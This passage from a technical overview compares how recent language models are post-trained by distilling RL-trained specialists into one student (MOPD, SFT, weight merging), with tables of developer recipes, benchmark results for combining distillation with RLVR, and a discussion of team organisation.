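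Nvidia suggests giving the specialists and the student a common SFT stage before they separate, or using the specialists to write SFT data for the student. It lacked the time and resources to test either systematically. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) objects that an SFT warmup forces the developer to balance all the subjects again, which training specialists was supposed to avoid. It proposes starting the student from the specialists' merged weights instead. In its tests, specialists were better at continuing answers begun by a merged student than by one that had gone through the SFT warmup, even when the merged student was no better on its own.

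### What developers have adopted

The table compares the recipes of six models, mainly as outlined by Interconnects and in Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026).

| Model | Specialists | Final stages |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | 6 | SFT on the specialists' answers, then one mixed RL run |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (January 2026) | About 6 | MOPD |
| GLM-5 (February 2026) | None | RL on reasoning, agent tasks and general tasks in sequence, then distillation from earlier checkpoints |
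| DeepSeek-V4 (April 2026) | 10 or more | MOPD |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (June 2026) | More than 10 | Two rounds of MOPD |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (June 2026) | 3 | SFT on the specialists' answers, then RL |

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 are closest to R1, because both use SFT to transfer what was learned through RL, then apply RL again. According to Wang and colleagues, Microsoft's last stage was light and focused on safety, unnecessary refusals and style, with some science and coding problems to preserve reasoning. GLM-5 is the clearest example of applying RL to one subject after another. Its final distillation stage uses earlier versions of the model as teachers to restore skills that declined during training.

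MOPD has continued to spread since August. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) describes two further stages of MOPD after RL. This time the student and the specialists started from the same RL checkpoint, which should reduce the mismatch that hampered the earlier model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a model with only two specialists, one for reasoning and agent tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation.

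Wide adoption shows that the method is practical, but it isn't a controlled comparison. Nvidia's published tests for Nemotron 3 Ultra mostly cover how to run MOPD, such as whether to use a warmup or sample several answers per prompt, rather than whether more mixed RL would have done as well. Developers also disagree on how to compare the teacher and student. DeepSeek-V4 and Beam use both models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary, while Nvidia found that scoring only the sampled token worked better on some agent tasks.

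### Combining distillation with RLVR

MOPD puts distillation after RL. Acikgoz and colleagues found that distillation after RL lowered a student's accuracy, but their teacher was an ordinary larger model, not a specialist trained from the student. With an ordinary larger model as the teacher, distillation seems to work better before RL.

Two later papers support this order. In *RL Starts before RL* (2026), distillation followed by RL beat both RL alone and SFT followed by RL on all eight text benchmarks. On AIME 2024, distillation barely changed the base model's score, from 24.9 to 24.2, but after RL the distilled model reached 57.7 and the base model 47.4. On tests that included images, the lead over RL alone was smaller, at 1.3 points. *OPDSearch+* (2026) applied the same sequence to questions that require searching for information. Distillation alone scored 36.6%, SFT followed by RL 41.9%,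 and distillation followed by RL 44.0%.

A developer could also use both signals in one stage. *Residual Advantage* (Chen and Pang, 2026) compared the options using Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student and Qwen3-8B as the teacher, with scores averaged over three mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| RLVR | 25.7 |
| On-policy distillation | 27.5 |
| RLVR with a distillation loss added | 26.1 |
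| On-policy distillation, then RLVR | 28.4 |
| Residual Advantage | 29.3 |

Training on the two losses in sequence scored 2.3 points higher than training on their sum with the same training budget. One reason may be that, in the sum, the teacher's preferences can outweigh the signal for whether the answer was correct.

Residual Advantage, Chen and Pang's method, prevents this by making the teacher's adjustments average zero within each answer. Suppose a correct answer of three tokens has an advantage of 1, and the teacher's weighted scores for the tokens are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.1. The method subtracts their average, 0.1, from each score and adds the results to 1, giving advantages of 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0, which still average 1. The check on the final answer determines how much credit the whole answer gets, and the teacher only changes how that credit is divided among the tokens.

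The method scored 0.9 points higher than the sequence, so a single stage that combines the signals carefully isn't necessarily worse. But the margin is small, and two of the three benchmarks are short AIME contests. Chen and Pang tested only one teacher and one subject, so their result doesn't show whether a developer with many specialists should add checked rewards to MOPD.

### Convenience for large teams

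Developers also argue that training specialists separately makes the work easier to organize. Ma and colleagues point out that each team can choose its own rewards and settings without affecting the others. If RL on software tasks becomes unstable, only that team has to restart, whereas restarting a mixed run sends every subject back to the beginning. Xie and colleagues, whose results favor mixed RL on accuracy, also acknowledge that changing the recipe for one subject may mean retuning the whole run.

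In the Interconnects episode, Lambert argues that an organization's structure shapes its training recipe, as it did with Olmo 3, although papers rarely discuss this influence. Timbers adds that training specialists for separate subjects makes it easy for more people to work on one model.

The convenience of training specialists separately is a good reason for a company with hundreds of researchers to accept somewhat higher training costs. A small team benefits less, since the same few people would have to train every specialist and then combine them. A company keeps most of the convenience whether it combines the specialists with MOPD, SFT or weight merging.
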